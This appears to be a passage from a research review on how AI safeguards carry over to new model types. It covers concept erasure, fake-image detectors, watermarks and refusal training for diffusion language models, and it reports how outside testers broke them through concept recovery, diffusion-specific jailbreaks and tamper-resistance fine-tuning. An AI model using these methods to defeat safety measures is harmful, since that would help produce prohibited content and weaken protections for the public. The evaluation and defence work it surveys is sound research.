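The lag is shorter when measured from the release of the particular model that a team set out to protect. EAR appeared five months after Janus-Pro, and BitMark six months after Infinity. Kerner and colleagues write that six months gave them enough time for their experiments, but that a larger version of Infinity, released less than three months before they submitted the paper, was too recent to test fully. They could not test Infinity's most powerful version because it was still private.

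## Experiments that apply existing safeguards to new kinds of model

In 2025 and 2026 several teams tried existing safeguards on new kinds of model. They tested concept erasure, synthetic image detectors and language model safety training, and their results are the best evidence on why the lag recurs. Some old tools failed outright. More often the basic idea still worked, but the tool relied on a false assumption about how the new model builds its output.

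### Erasure in a next-scale model

ESD and many related erasure methods compare a diffusion model's noise predictions with and without the unwanted concept. They can do this at a single denoising step because the steps are fairly independent and a mistake at one does little harm to the others.

*Closing the Safety Gap* tried this approach on the next-scale model Infinity. The obvious translation treats each grid of tokens as if it were a denoising step. With $g_i$ for grid number $i$, $g_{<i}$ for the coarser grids before it, $c$ for the prompt that names the concept and $n$ for a neutral version of it, training minimises

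$$\mathbb{E}_i\,\big\|\,P_{\text{new}}(g_i \mid g_{<i}, c) - P_{\text{old}}(g_i \mid g_{<i}, n)\,\big\|^2.$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}$ is the prediction of the copy being trained, and $P_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the frozen original. A small error in an early grid becomes part of the input to the next, which adds its own error, and after several grids the picture collapses.

The remedy, VARE, gives both copies of the model the same starting material. The original model first draws a picture from the neutral prompt, and the program saves its grids as $s_1, s_2$ and so on. Both copies then predict each grid from the saved ones:

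$$\mathbb{E}_i\,\big\|\,P_{\text{new}}(g_i \mid s_{<i}, c) - P_{\text{old}}(g_i \mid s_{<i}, n)\,\big\|^2.$$

To erase Van Gogh's style, for example, the trainable copy receives the coarse grids of an ordinary oil painting of an apple. It learns to finish that painting when prompted for a Van Gogh, and it never builds on its own mistakes. The team also tried saving the grids of a picture that contained the concept, which reduced the collapse but still gave poor results.

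The paper's full method, S-VARE, adds a rule to ignore any token with fewer than 25% wrong bits, because Infinity's developers trained the model to tolerate errors in up to 30% of its bits. It also adds a penalty for changes in how the model responds to neutral prompts.

The next table shows what happened when the team erased nudity from Infinity-2B, a version with about two billion parameters. A classifier counted sensitive body parts, such as exposed breasts, and ordinary ones, such as feet.

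| Method | Sensitive detections | Ordinary body detections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 112 |
| UCE | 122 | 100 |
| ESD-x | 26 | 6 |
| ESD-u | 21 | 2 |
| VARE with the plain squared error above | 32 | 34 |
| S-VARE | 5 | 57 |

The adapted ESD-u removed 87% of the sensitive detections and 98% of the ordinary ones, which fell from 112 to 2. Some loss is natural, since clothing hides ordinary body parts too, but a fall this large suggests that the edited model could hardly draw people any more. UCE, a diffusion method that calculates new attention weights from a formula, left most of the nudity in place. S-VARE came closest to removing only the target, but it also removed half of the ordinary detections, which fits poorly with the paper's description of the method as "surgical".

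A test with churches showed the same kind of damage. Both ESD-u and S-VARE made churches almost unrecognisable to a classifier, which identified them with about 4% accuracy. But its accuracy on other objects fell from 76% to 50% with ESD-u and barely changed with S-VARE.

The older methods in these comparisons ran only inside VARE. According to the paper, they cannot be used on this type of model without it. The table therefore compares several ways of scoring errors after VARE had repaired the main fault. It does not measure how much the repair achieved, and the paper illustrates the original collapse with sample pictures instead of scores.

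### Erasure in token-by-token models

*Obliviate* found a related fault in models that predict one image token at a time. Before choosing a token, such a model gives every entry in its codebook a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A direct translation of ESD applies the old formula to the scores. With $z$ for the frozen model's scores at position $k$, $\varnothing$ for an empty prompt and $\eta$ for the strength of erasure, the target is

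$$z_{\text{target}} = z(\bar{x}_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[z(\hat{x}_{<k}, c) - z(\bar{x}_{<k}, \varnothing)\big].$$

Here $\hat{x}_{<k}$ stands for the tokens generated so far in a picture drawn from the concept prompt, and $\bar{x}_{<k}$ for those in a picture drawn from the empty prompt. In a diffusion model, ESD makes both predictions about the same noisy image, so the difference between them reflects the prompt. In this case, the predictions are about two separate pictures. Halfway through generation, one might show a drinks can and the other a mountain, so most of the difference would have nothing to do with the concept. When the team used this target to erase the Coca-Cola brand from the model Liquid, the pictures degraded badly well before the logo disappeared.

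*Obliviate* changes the method in three ways, beginning with the mismatched pictures. The frozen model draws one picture that contains the concept, and then makes both predictions from that picture:

$$z_{\text{target}} = z(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[z(\hat{x}_{<k}, c) - z(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing)\big].$$

Without a prompt, the model tends to drift towards neutral content, even when the unfinished picture already contains the start of the concept. The predictions with and without the prompt therefore differ most at the tokens that continue the concept.

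The next change is to train on every token in the picture at once, which adds little computation because a transformer can score all the positions in a finished sequence together. With this change, erasure began within 20 training steps, whereas the team saw none in the first 40 when it used shared pictures but updated on isolated tokens.

Finally, the method trains the model to match the full set of target probabilities and not just the most likely token. Many image tokens are near-synonyms, so insisting on a single one causes needless changes. With $N$ for the number of tokens and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities from the copy in training, the program minimises

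$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{(k)}_{\text{target}} \,\|\, p^{(k)}_\theta\big), \qquad p^{(k)}_{\text{target}} = \text{softmax}\big(z^{(k)}_{\text{target}}\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training on single tokens erased nudity almost as well, but it worsened Liquid's image-quality score from 15.4 to 23.2 (lower is better).

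The hardest nudity test used Ring-A-Bell, a benchmark of prompts designed to get past concept erasure. The figures are the percentage of images in which a classifier found nudity.

| Method | Liquid | Emu3-Gen | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58 | 82.10 | 55.79 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, adapted | 58.95 | 48.43 | 22.10 |
| Negative prompting | 35.79 | 24.21 | 18.95 |
| EAR | Not tested | Not tested | 11.58 |
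| *Obliviate* | 3.15 | 11.57 | 1.05 |

Negative prompting steers a model away from a named concept during image generation and needs no training. It is simpler than Safe Latent Diffusion, a 2022 safeguard that uses similar steering, but worked better on all three models in these tests. Adapting Safe Latent Diffusion to Janus-Pro raised nudity in its images from 14.4% to 20.3% on the real user prompts in I2P. That safeguard adds thresholds and scaling designed for noise predictions, and these diffusion-specific parts may have transferred badly.

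*Obliviate* also preserved Janus-Pro's image quality better than EAR did, the method Fan and colleagues had published a year earlier. The quality score, where lower is better, was 12.4 before erasure, 12.3 after *Obliviate* and 31.6 after EAR.

Gore was much harder to erase than the Coca-Cola logo, which almost vanished from all three models. Detections of gore fell from 88% to 39% on Liquid, but only from 95% to 78% on Janus-Pro. Diffusion models show a similar contrast between broad and narrow concepts, so the difficulty probably depends more on the concept than on the type of model. The team also removed one or two kinds of object from Janus-Pro completely, but when it tried to remove five together, a classifier still found them in 48% of the relevant pictures on average.

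### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

Many detectors learn the traces of the particular generators in their training data, so they may fail when the model changes, even though they examine only the finished picture.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained 11 detectors on images from ProGAN (an early GAN) and Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, the 2019 detector by Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues, caught 95.3% of ProGAN's images but only 9.1% of those from the newer StyleGAN3 and 0.7% of those from StyleGAN-XL, even though both are also GANs.

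Newer detectors did better. One based on CLIP, the model behind Stable Diffusion's filter, caught 97% of StyleGAN-XL's images but wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real photographs. SAFE, published in 2025, caught 90% and wrongly flagged 3.5% of real ones.

None of the 11 recognised more than a quarter of the images from BlendFace, a face-swapping tool. But the training images showed only cars, cats, chairs and horses, so some of the failure may come from the unfamiliar subject rather than the way BlendFace works.

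Detectors often show a similar drop when applied to a different paradigm. The literature review in *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization* (2026) cites an earlier finding that detectors trained only on GAN images do much worse on diffusion images. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) tested the reverse. Three detectors set up for diffusion images scored between 49.8% and 50.8% on StyleGAN images, no better than guessing. But an older one, DIRE, scored 94.3%, and the paper's own method scored 95.8%.

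AEROBLADE, one of the three that failed, measures how accurately a latent diffusion model's compression network can rebuild a picture. StyleGAN has no such network, so its images lack the trace AEROBLADE was built to find. DIRE also rebuilds the picture, but with a full diffusion model, and the patterns it learned from the reconstruction errors still applied to StyleGAN images.

Detectors can do very well on models they were not trained on, if those models work in a familiar way. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports 99.91% average accuracy on unseen diffusion models. However, *Where Detectors Fail* (May 2026) still describes unfamiliar generators as a central challenge, which it attributes to detectors fitting too closely to one generator's flaws.

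### Two detectors for autoregressive images

D³QE, a detector by Zhang and colleagues, uses a frozen encoder from LlamaGen to convert a picture into a grid of vectors, and turns each vector into a token by rounding it to the nearest of 16,384 codebook entries. It then calculates the rounding error at each point in the grid.

During training, the program also counts how often each entry appears in real and generated pictures. Generated pictures use the most common entries three to five times as often as real ones. A small transformer takes the errors as input and uses the difference in counts to decide which parts of the picture to compare. The program combines the transformer's output with a general description of the picture from CLIP, and a classifier makes the final decision.

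Zhang and colleagues trained D³QE and six older detectors on real photographs and LlamaGen images, then tested them on images from other models. Half of the test images were real, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Detector | LlamaGen | VAR | Infinity | Average of seven autoregressive models | Average of seven GANs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' (2019) | 99.9% | 50.3% | 50.9% | 64.9% | 50.0% |
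| NPR | 100.0% | 56.9% | 88.5% | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| UnivFD, based on CLIP | 89.9% | 80.5% | 71.7% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| D³QE | 97.2% | 85.3% | 62.9% | 82.1% | 83.7% |

The 2019 detector was designed for GANs, but after training on images from LlamaGen it could no longer recognise GAN images. Its training images therefore largely determine what it can detect. This makes the failure easier to fix than a design fault, provided someone has collected images from the new model.

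D³QE had the best average, but it beat UnivFD by only 2.5 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the CLIP features, their detector scored 79.6%, so most of its performance came from CLIP, a general-purpose vision model, and not from the codebook. On Infinity, D³QE did far worse than NPR, an older tool that detects traces left when a generator enlarges an image.

Accuracy can also understate how well an old detector works. NPR labelled only 51.4% of the images correctly in the ProGAN test, but it scored 93% on average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones. Its ranking was mostly right but its cut-off was in the wrong place, which a defender could fix with a modest set of labelled examples. The 2019 detector's average precision on GANs was 46.8%, so moving its cut-off would not have helped.

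Damm, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *PRADA*, used another trace. Anyone with access to an autoregressive model can calculate how likely it would have been to produce a given picture. PRADA makes this calculation twice for each token $x_t$, with a description $c$ of the picture and without one, and compares the results:

$$\Delta^\alpha(x_t, c) = (2-\alpha)\,\log p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t}) - \alpha\,\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

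The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two probabilities. At $\alpha = 1$, the formula measures how much the description raises the token's probability. If the picture came without a prompt, a captioning model writes the description.

A very small neural network, with 321 parameters, converts each result into a score. For a next-scale model with $S$ grids, PRADA averages the scores within each grid, multiplies each average, $m_s$, by a weight for that grid, $w_s$, and adds up the results:

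$$\text{total score} = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_S m_S.$$

The program repeats this for each candidate model and attributes the picture to the one with the highest score. If no score is above zero, it treats the picture as real or of unknown origin.

Damm and colleagues learned the settings separately for each model, because a fixed formula tuned for one autoregressive model can fail on another. One that earlier researchers had tuned for VAR did no better than chance on Infinity. The team used 250 real and 250 generated images per model, though 25 of each were enough for good results on models that take text prompts.

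The next table gives the probability that a detector scores a random generated image above a random real one. Random guessing would give 50%, and the measure does not depend on a cut-off.

| Detector | Designed for autoregressive images? | Models that draw from fixed categories | Models that take text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | No | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| RINE | No | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Corvi | No | 96.2% | 97.0% |
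| D³QE | Yes | 96.6% | 76.5% |
| PRADA | Yes | 93.7% | 99.4% |

These results weaken the case that autoregressive images need their own detectors. Three general or diffusion-based detectors already worked well on them, while D³QE, which was designed for them, struggled on models that take text prompts, scoring 58.3% on Infinity. Damm and colleagues suspect that D³QE had partly learned the content or file format of ImageNet, the photo collection that supplied its real training images. PRADA also had an advantage over its rivals because the team had adjusted it to each model in the test.

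PRADA is more distinctive for identifying which model made a picture. It was correct 96.3% of the time for models that take text prompts and 88.0% of the time for the others. But it needs each model's internal probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model such as GPT-4o. Checking a picture against each candidate model also takes as much computation as making a picture.

### Diffusion language models

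Language models went through the opposite change. In February 2025 researchers released LLaDA, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters that writes text by diffusion. It begins with a row of blanks, predicts a word for every blank at once, keeps the most probable predictions, and repeats this until the text is complete. In principle it can fill the blanks in any order, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right.

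Some existing safety training carried over to diffusion models. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaDA, a diffusion model, complied with 14.6% of plainly harmful requests, and that additional standard refusal training reduced this to 5.0%. Attacks built for ordinary language models also tend to work less well on diffusion models. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that one such attack succeeded 16% of the time on a later version of LLaDA, compared with about 50% on an ordinary model.

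The new weakness came from diffusion models' ability to write in any order. Refusal training mostly affects the beginning of an answer, which is a known problem in ordinary language models, but in a diffusion model harmful text can appear at any position and at any stage. Jeung and colleagues compared LLaDA with a version that had no safety training, and found that the two behaved very differently in the first few steps and much the same after that. An attack designed for diffusion models succeeded against LLaDA 82.9% of the time. Ordinary refusal training, which had worked well on direct requests, lowered this only to 79.6%.

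The earliest defence in this group came out in August 2025, six months after LLaDA. Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found in *Where to Start Alignment?* that the middle of LLaDA's answer matters more for safety than the beginning. Their method, MOSA, rewards the model for placing a refusal and an end-of-text marker between the 20th and 60th tokens, so that even an answer that starts badly should stop early. Training took 12 minutes on two graphics processors.

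Xie and colleagues argue that defenders of LLaDA have an advantage because the model tends to write from left to right in practice and attackers have trouble influencing the middle of an answer. In their tests, an attack aimed at the start of an answer succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for one aimed at the middle. But this argument only covers attackers who are limited to sending prompts. Someone who has downloaded LLaDA's weights also controls how the model fills in the blanks.

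A2D, published in September, protects every position. The training program takes a harmful answer, blanks out a random share of its words and teaches the model to put an end-of-text marker in each blank. With $M$ for the set of blanks, $\tilde{y}$ for the partly blanked answer and $q_\theta$ for the model's predictions, it minimises

$$-\sum_{i \in M} \log q_\theta(y^*_i \mid \tilde{y}).$$

The target $y^*_i$ is the end marker if the answer is harmful and the original word if it is safe. Because the number of blanks varies from a few to nearly all, the model is trained to stop both early and late in the writing. A2D cut the diffusion-specific attack's success rate from 82.9% to 1.3%, with little change in LLaDA's scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It also reduced compliance with direct requests to 2.1%.

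Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, published a defence in the same month that needs no retraining. They noticed that LLaDA often considers words of refusal and words of agreement at the same time, and that its habit of keeping the most confident predictions can discard the refusal. DiffuGuard adds some randomness to the choice. At step $n$ of $N$, it ranks each predicted word by

$$(1-\alpha_n)\cdot\text{confidence} + \alpha_n R, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\right),$$

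where $R$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The randomness is strongest at the beginning, when a refusal has the most influence over the rest of the answer, and fades to zero so that the finished text still makes sense. DiffuGuard also checks for signs that an attack has distorted the model's internal activity. If it finds them, it blanks out part of the first block of text and has the model rewrite it.

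The team compared DiffuGuard with an older safeguard, Self-reminder, which adds safety instructions to the prompt. Each figure is the percentage of attacks on LLaDA that succeeded.

| Defence | General jailbreak prompts | Attack designed for diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 98.7% |
| Self-reminder | 16.0% | 97.5% |
| DiffuGuard | 21.0% | 51.9% |
| Both | 8.5% | 39.0% |

Self-reminder, the older safeguard, worked better than DiffuGuard against the familiar attack but made almost no difference to the new, diffusion-specific one. Across four diffusion language models and six kinds of attack, DiffuGuard alone cut the average success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%, and using both defences cut it to 14.7%, so much of the total improvement depends on a tool that already existed. Self-reminder also greatly weakened another diffusion-specific attack on LLaDA, though it did little against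 the same attack on a different model, Dream.

### What carries over

The safeguards that depend least on a model's inner workings are the easiest to reuse. VARE and *Obliviate* both measured their results with NudeNet, an existing nudity classifier, and together they covered four autoregressive models. This shows that an output filter can run on the output of a new type of model, although its error rate may be different. Jovanović and colleagues' tests showed that watermarks added to finished pictures can also be reused.

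Filtering the training data should also transfer to new kinds of model, because it changes what a model learns from, not how it produces output. This is an inference, since the strongest evidence for filtering, from *Deep Ignorance*, comes from ordinary language models that write one token at a time.

Erasure methods take more work to apply to new kinds of model because they act on a model's predictions, which mean different things in different designs. Watermarks hidden in a diffusion model's starting noise also take more work, as does PRADA, which has to be adjusted for each new model.

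The experiments probably exaggerate how badly old methods transfer, because the people who adapted them were usually promoting a replacement. *Closing the Safety Gap* ran ESD at the strength originally chosen for Stable Diffusion, which is reasonable but not necessarily best for Infinity. Directly translating another diffusion method, AC-N, destroyed the model's ability to follow prompts, so the team gave it a new training target. The result the paper labels AC-N is the plain version of VARE.

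Small choices can determine whether a method seems to work. *Obliviate* found that the Coca-Cola logo remained in 4% of Emu3-Gen's pictures when the logo was described by name, but in 91% when a longer description of its lettering and colours was used. A rival who had tested the method with the longer description would have concluded that it hardly worked.

EAR's results in the same paper need similar caution. On Janus-Pro, EAR reduced the share of pictures with the Coca-Cola brand only from 88% to 86%. But the *Obliviate* team had trained that version itself, so the poor result could reflect either EAR's limits or an unsuitable set-up. The nudity comparison is better evidence because it used the edited model that Fan and colleagues had released.

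## Experiments that test how well new safeguards hold up

Outside testers have found serious faults in most of the new safeguards they have examined, often within a year, so the date the first safeguard appears is a poor guide to when a dependable one will arrive.

### The filter shipped with Stable Diffusion

In October 2022, less than two months after Stable Diffusion's public release, Rando and colleagues published their audit of its image filter. The filter was mainly meant to block sexual images but did so unreliably, and it didn't screen for violence. Some simple requests for explicit pictures got past it about half the time.

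The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. Rando and colleagues thought the lack of documentation made the problem worse, because application developers could not judge the risk or decide whether to add stronger checks. They proposed that developers keep a public list of a filter's known failures, as the security field does for ordinary software.

In 2023 Yiting Qu and colleagues built a classifier that outperformed the safety checkers supplied with image models at the time. But they ran the comparison themselves, so it does not show that their classifier would withstand a hostile audit.

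### Erased concepts that came back

Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD in March 2023. Five months later, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) showed that erased concepts could be recovered from models protected by ESD and other methods. The study eventually covered seven methods, and none had fully removed the concepts it targeted.

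The next table gives their results for ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes. Each figure is the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the object that the method was meant to remove. The recovery test did not change the edited model's weights.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 77.9% | Not applicable |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
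| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium strength | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Negative prompting | 28.6% | 76.2% |

A good score on ordinary prompts was a poor guide to how much erased content remained in the model. Ablating Concepts had the best score on these prompts, but more of the erased content came back than with Selective Amnesia, which had scored much worse. Some individual erasures held. For example, churches erased with Forget-Me-Not stayed at 0% in both tests.

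The recovery test could have taught the models something new instead of uncovering what they already contained. To check this, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits and withheld one digit from one of them. Recovery worked much worse for the missing digit, which suggests that the erased concepts had mostly still been present in the models tested earlier. They concluded that the erasure methods probably acted as input filters, blocking familiar descriptions of a concept without removing it.

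*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (December 2024) reported that models could still produce images of an erased concept, whichever of the examined erasure methods had been used. *Erased or Dormant* (2025) found that a little further training restored objects erased with ESD or UCE, often in convincing detail.

### Erasure methods trained to resist recovery

Developers responded by building recovery attempts into the erasure process, which repeatedly searches for what remains of the concept and removes it. In its own tests, *Receler* (November 2023), an early method designed to resist recovery attempts, blocked prompts for nudity and violence that had defeated ESD and UCE.

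Yin and colleagues compared several of these methods in October 2025. The figures below are success rates for recovering an erased concept, averaged over ordinary prompts and three sets of prompts designed to defeat erasure. S-GRACE is the team's own method, and some of the figures for the other methods come from the papers that introduced them.

| Method | Nudity | Violence | Van Gogh's style | Church |
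|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.1% | 85.4% | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 48.8% | 69.5% | 19.5% | 43.0% |
| R.A.C.E. | 30.2% | 58.3% | 1.0% | 18.5% |
| Receler | 25.3% | 66.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.4% | Not tested | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| S-GRACE | 8.8% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

This is progress, at least for narrow concepts. Several methods removed Van Gogh's style almost completely, and a rival team's tests confirmed it. Nudity was harder to remove, and Receler barely outperformed ESD on violence. Even S-GRACE failed about half the time on illegal activity, a third broad category.

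Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE also remains vulnerable to the recovery test Pham and colleagues published two years earlier. The scores in the table therefore show resistance only to the three newer tests.

Measured failure rates also depend on the choice of test. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method allowed sexual images for only 0.7% to 2.0% of the prompts in four adversarial collections, compared with 51% to 83% for ESD. Chen and colleagues also tested RECE, an older method, and found a 15% failure rate on prompts from one attack tool. Yin and colleagues list a 65% failure rate for RECE with the same tool, a figure they took from RECE's developers. Chen and colleagues used ready-made collections of prompts, whereas the higher figure seems to come from new prompts generated against the edited model, which would be a harder test. TRCE's failure rates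 may also be higher on that test.

A model can also pass these tests because it no longer produces usable images. When Yin and colleagues switched off either of the two parts of S-GRACE that protect other content, attacks never succeeded, but the model could not draw coherent pictures. Less extreme damage is common. *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark for side effects, and found that existing methods fell short in preserving image quality.

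In November 2026, researchers were still working on how to check a model after a concept had been erased from it. That month, *What Remains After Concept Erasure* proposed auditing diffusion models with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that separate a model's internal activity into simpler features.

### How durable are safeguards in open language models?

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presented a safeguard called TAR in August 2024. Four months later, in December, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to the tests could make TAR fail. It found the same for RepNoise, a defence for Llama 2 that Rosati and colleagues had published seven months earlier.

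RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the same model, settings, code and data, but randomized the order of the examples. The original test had no randomness, so repeating it would have given the same result each time. In five runs with different random orders, some attacks succeeded. Random variation was also enough to defeat TAR, even though the team mainly tested a revised version at its developers' request.

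TAR's developers originally claimed that it resisted 5,000 fine-tuning steps, based on tests against 28 attacks. Most of those attacks were fine-tuning runs with different settings, so the tests were less varied than the number suggests. The abstract of the 2025 conference version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to only "hundreds of steps".

Qi and colleagues also found that a model's score on WMDP, the proxy test for dangerous knowledge, was sometimes unrelated to whether the model had lost that knowledge. A low score can therefore make a safeguard look durable when the information is still easy to recover.

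The tests above covered two defences. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) was much broader, testing 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The attacks included harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning that might weaken a safeguard by accident, and changes to a model's internal activity. For each pairing of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

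An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, the search could produce a model that complied with every request but was too damaged to be much help. When the team removed the rule, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

The main measure, StrongREJECT, scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complies. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their most damaging attack. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 with published defences, and only two showed any improvement:

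- CRL, which trains a model to separate harmful from harmless material internally, kept the model's general ability intact. It reduced the harm from accidental tampering from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference to the average for malicious tampering, which stayed at 0.85.
- TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12. However, the protected model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro even before anyone tampered with it, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to follow the required answer format explains 8 points of that loss, and wrong answers explain the rest.

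Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10 but still left the models highly vulnerable. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, which used few training steps and mostly harmless data. After the team tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harm score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. But it reduced the score on another model only to 0.41, and gave little protection against the stronger version of the attack.

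These results apply to safeguards that teach a model to refuse, not to models that never learned the dangerous material, such as those O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. Most of the models in TamperBench were also small, with up to eight billion parameters, although two larger ones were just as easy to tamper with in early tests.

Attacks that require no fine-tuning can also weaken these defences. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav) reported that such methods raised attack success from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96% on models protected by TAR or SEAM. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) had introduced SEAM a year earlier. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise argues that fine-tuning tests alone don't fully measure tamper resistance.

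### Detectors outside the laboratory

Detectors face a different test because the material they judge keeps changing, even when nobody is trying to defeat them. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected media that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages.

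The team tested open-source detectors on this material and on the datasets used in the papers that introduced those detectors. It scored them by AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine items, where 0.50 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Image detector | Original test data | Material from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 |

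On average, AUC fell by 45% for images, 48% for audio and 50% for video. Commercial detectors did better, with the best reaching 82% accuracy on images, 89% on audio and 78% on video. The best image detector was right about 99% of the images it flagged as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

New kinds of generator account for part of the problem. Two of the video detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models. After Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on part of the new collection, the gap shrank to about 5%. Retraining helped image detectors much less, and no open-source image detector exceeded 69% accuracy afterwards. The researchers suspect they had too few images to train on.

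The collection is probably harder to classify than ordinary online media, because people often submitted items they could not judge themselves. The audio results make commercial tools look more accurate than they are, because when the team could not trace a recording's source, it labelled the recording fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Later research gives little sign that detectors have caught up. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which proposes a detector that adapts over time, cites several other tests with similar results. In one, leading detectors performed near chance on images chosen because they fool people. *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) also found that leading detectors failed on face images that commercial chatbots had retouched.

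### Watermarks

Bang An and colleagues published WAVES, a benchmark for image watermarks, in January 2024. Stable Signature was weak when another generative model redrew the picture, and Tree-Ring was vulnerable to small changes designed to defeat its detector. StegaStamp, an older watermark added to finished images, was the most robust of the three. Two of Tree-Ring's developers were on the WAVES team, so the benchmark was not fully independent, but they had little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own method.

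In May 2024 Yuepeng Hu and colleagues showed that people with a model's weights could also remove Stable Signature from the model, with little loss of image quality. In a NeurIPS contest later that year, teams tried to remove watermarks without spoiling the pictures. The winners removed about 96% of the watermarks.

The newer watermarks for autoregressive models have had less outside testing. Most of their robustness figures come from the teams that designed them, and several of those teams found serious weaknesses themselves.

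### How long each safeguard lasted

The intervals in this table are upper limits, because someone may have documented a failure earlier.

| Safeguard | Published | Failure documented by | Months | Has a later version held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | August 2022 | October 2022 | 2 | Not established |
| ESD | March 2023 | August 2023 | 5 | For some art styles and objects, in limited tests |
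| Stable Signature | March 2023 | January 2024 | 10 | Not established |
| Tree-Ring | May 2023 | January 2024 | 8 | Not established |
| Receler | November 2023 | October 2025 | 23 | Not for nudity or violence |
| NPR detector | December 2023 | March 2025 | 15 | No; retraining brought only modest gains |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | December 2024 | 7 | Not established |
| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 | No; the revised version also failed |
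| SEAM | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 | Not established |

A longer interval may only mean that nobody tested the safeguard sooner, not that it was stronger. The failures also varied in severity. Receler still blocked most attempts to produce nudity, while NPR did little better than guessing.

### Can a breakable safeguard still be useful?

One objection to all these tests is that they set too high a standard. Most people who might misuse a model are not security researchers, and a safeguard that an expert can defeat may still stop someone with less skill or patience. Qi and colleagues accept that a defence could make misuse harder on average without stopping the most determined attacker. They compare this with safes, some of which are certified to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, a rating that is useful because its limits are explicit.

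TamperBench offers some support for this view, since Booster's success against the weaker attack suggests that a defence could prevent some accidental damage even if it fails against a deliberate effort. The recovery tests for image models also required technical skill and access to the weights, so they do not show that a typical user could bring back an erased concept.

But any protection based on cost tends to weaken over time. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the computation needed to overcome *Deep Ignorance*'s filtering cost only about $200. If computing costs fall by a factor of $r$ each year, a safeguard that must stay beyond an attacker's budget $B$ for $T$ years needs a present-day removal cost of at least

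$$C = B \times r^{T}.$$

For a safeguard to keep out someone with $10,000 for three years, removing it would have to cost about $27,000 today if only hardware improves, at 1.4 times a year. If better algorithms raise the rate to 4.2 times a year, removing it would have to cost about $740,000. The essay's $200 estimate comes from a model with about seven billion parameters, and nobody yet knows how the cost changes with size. Larger models cost more to train, but they may need fewer examples to recover what they lack.

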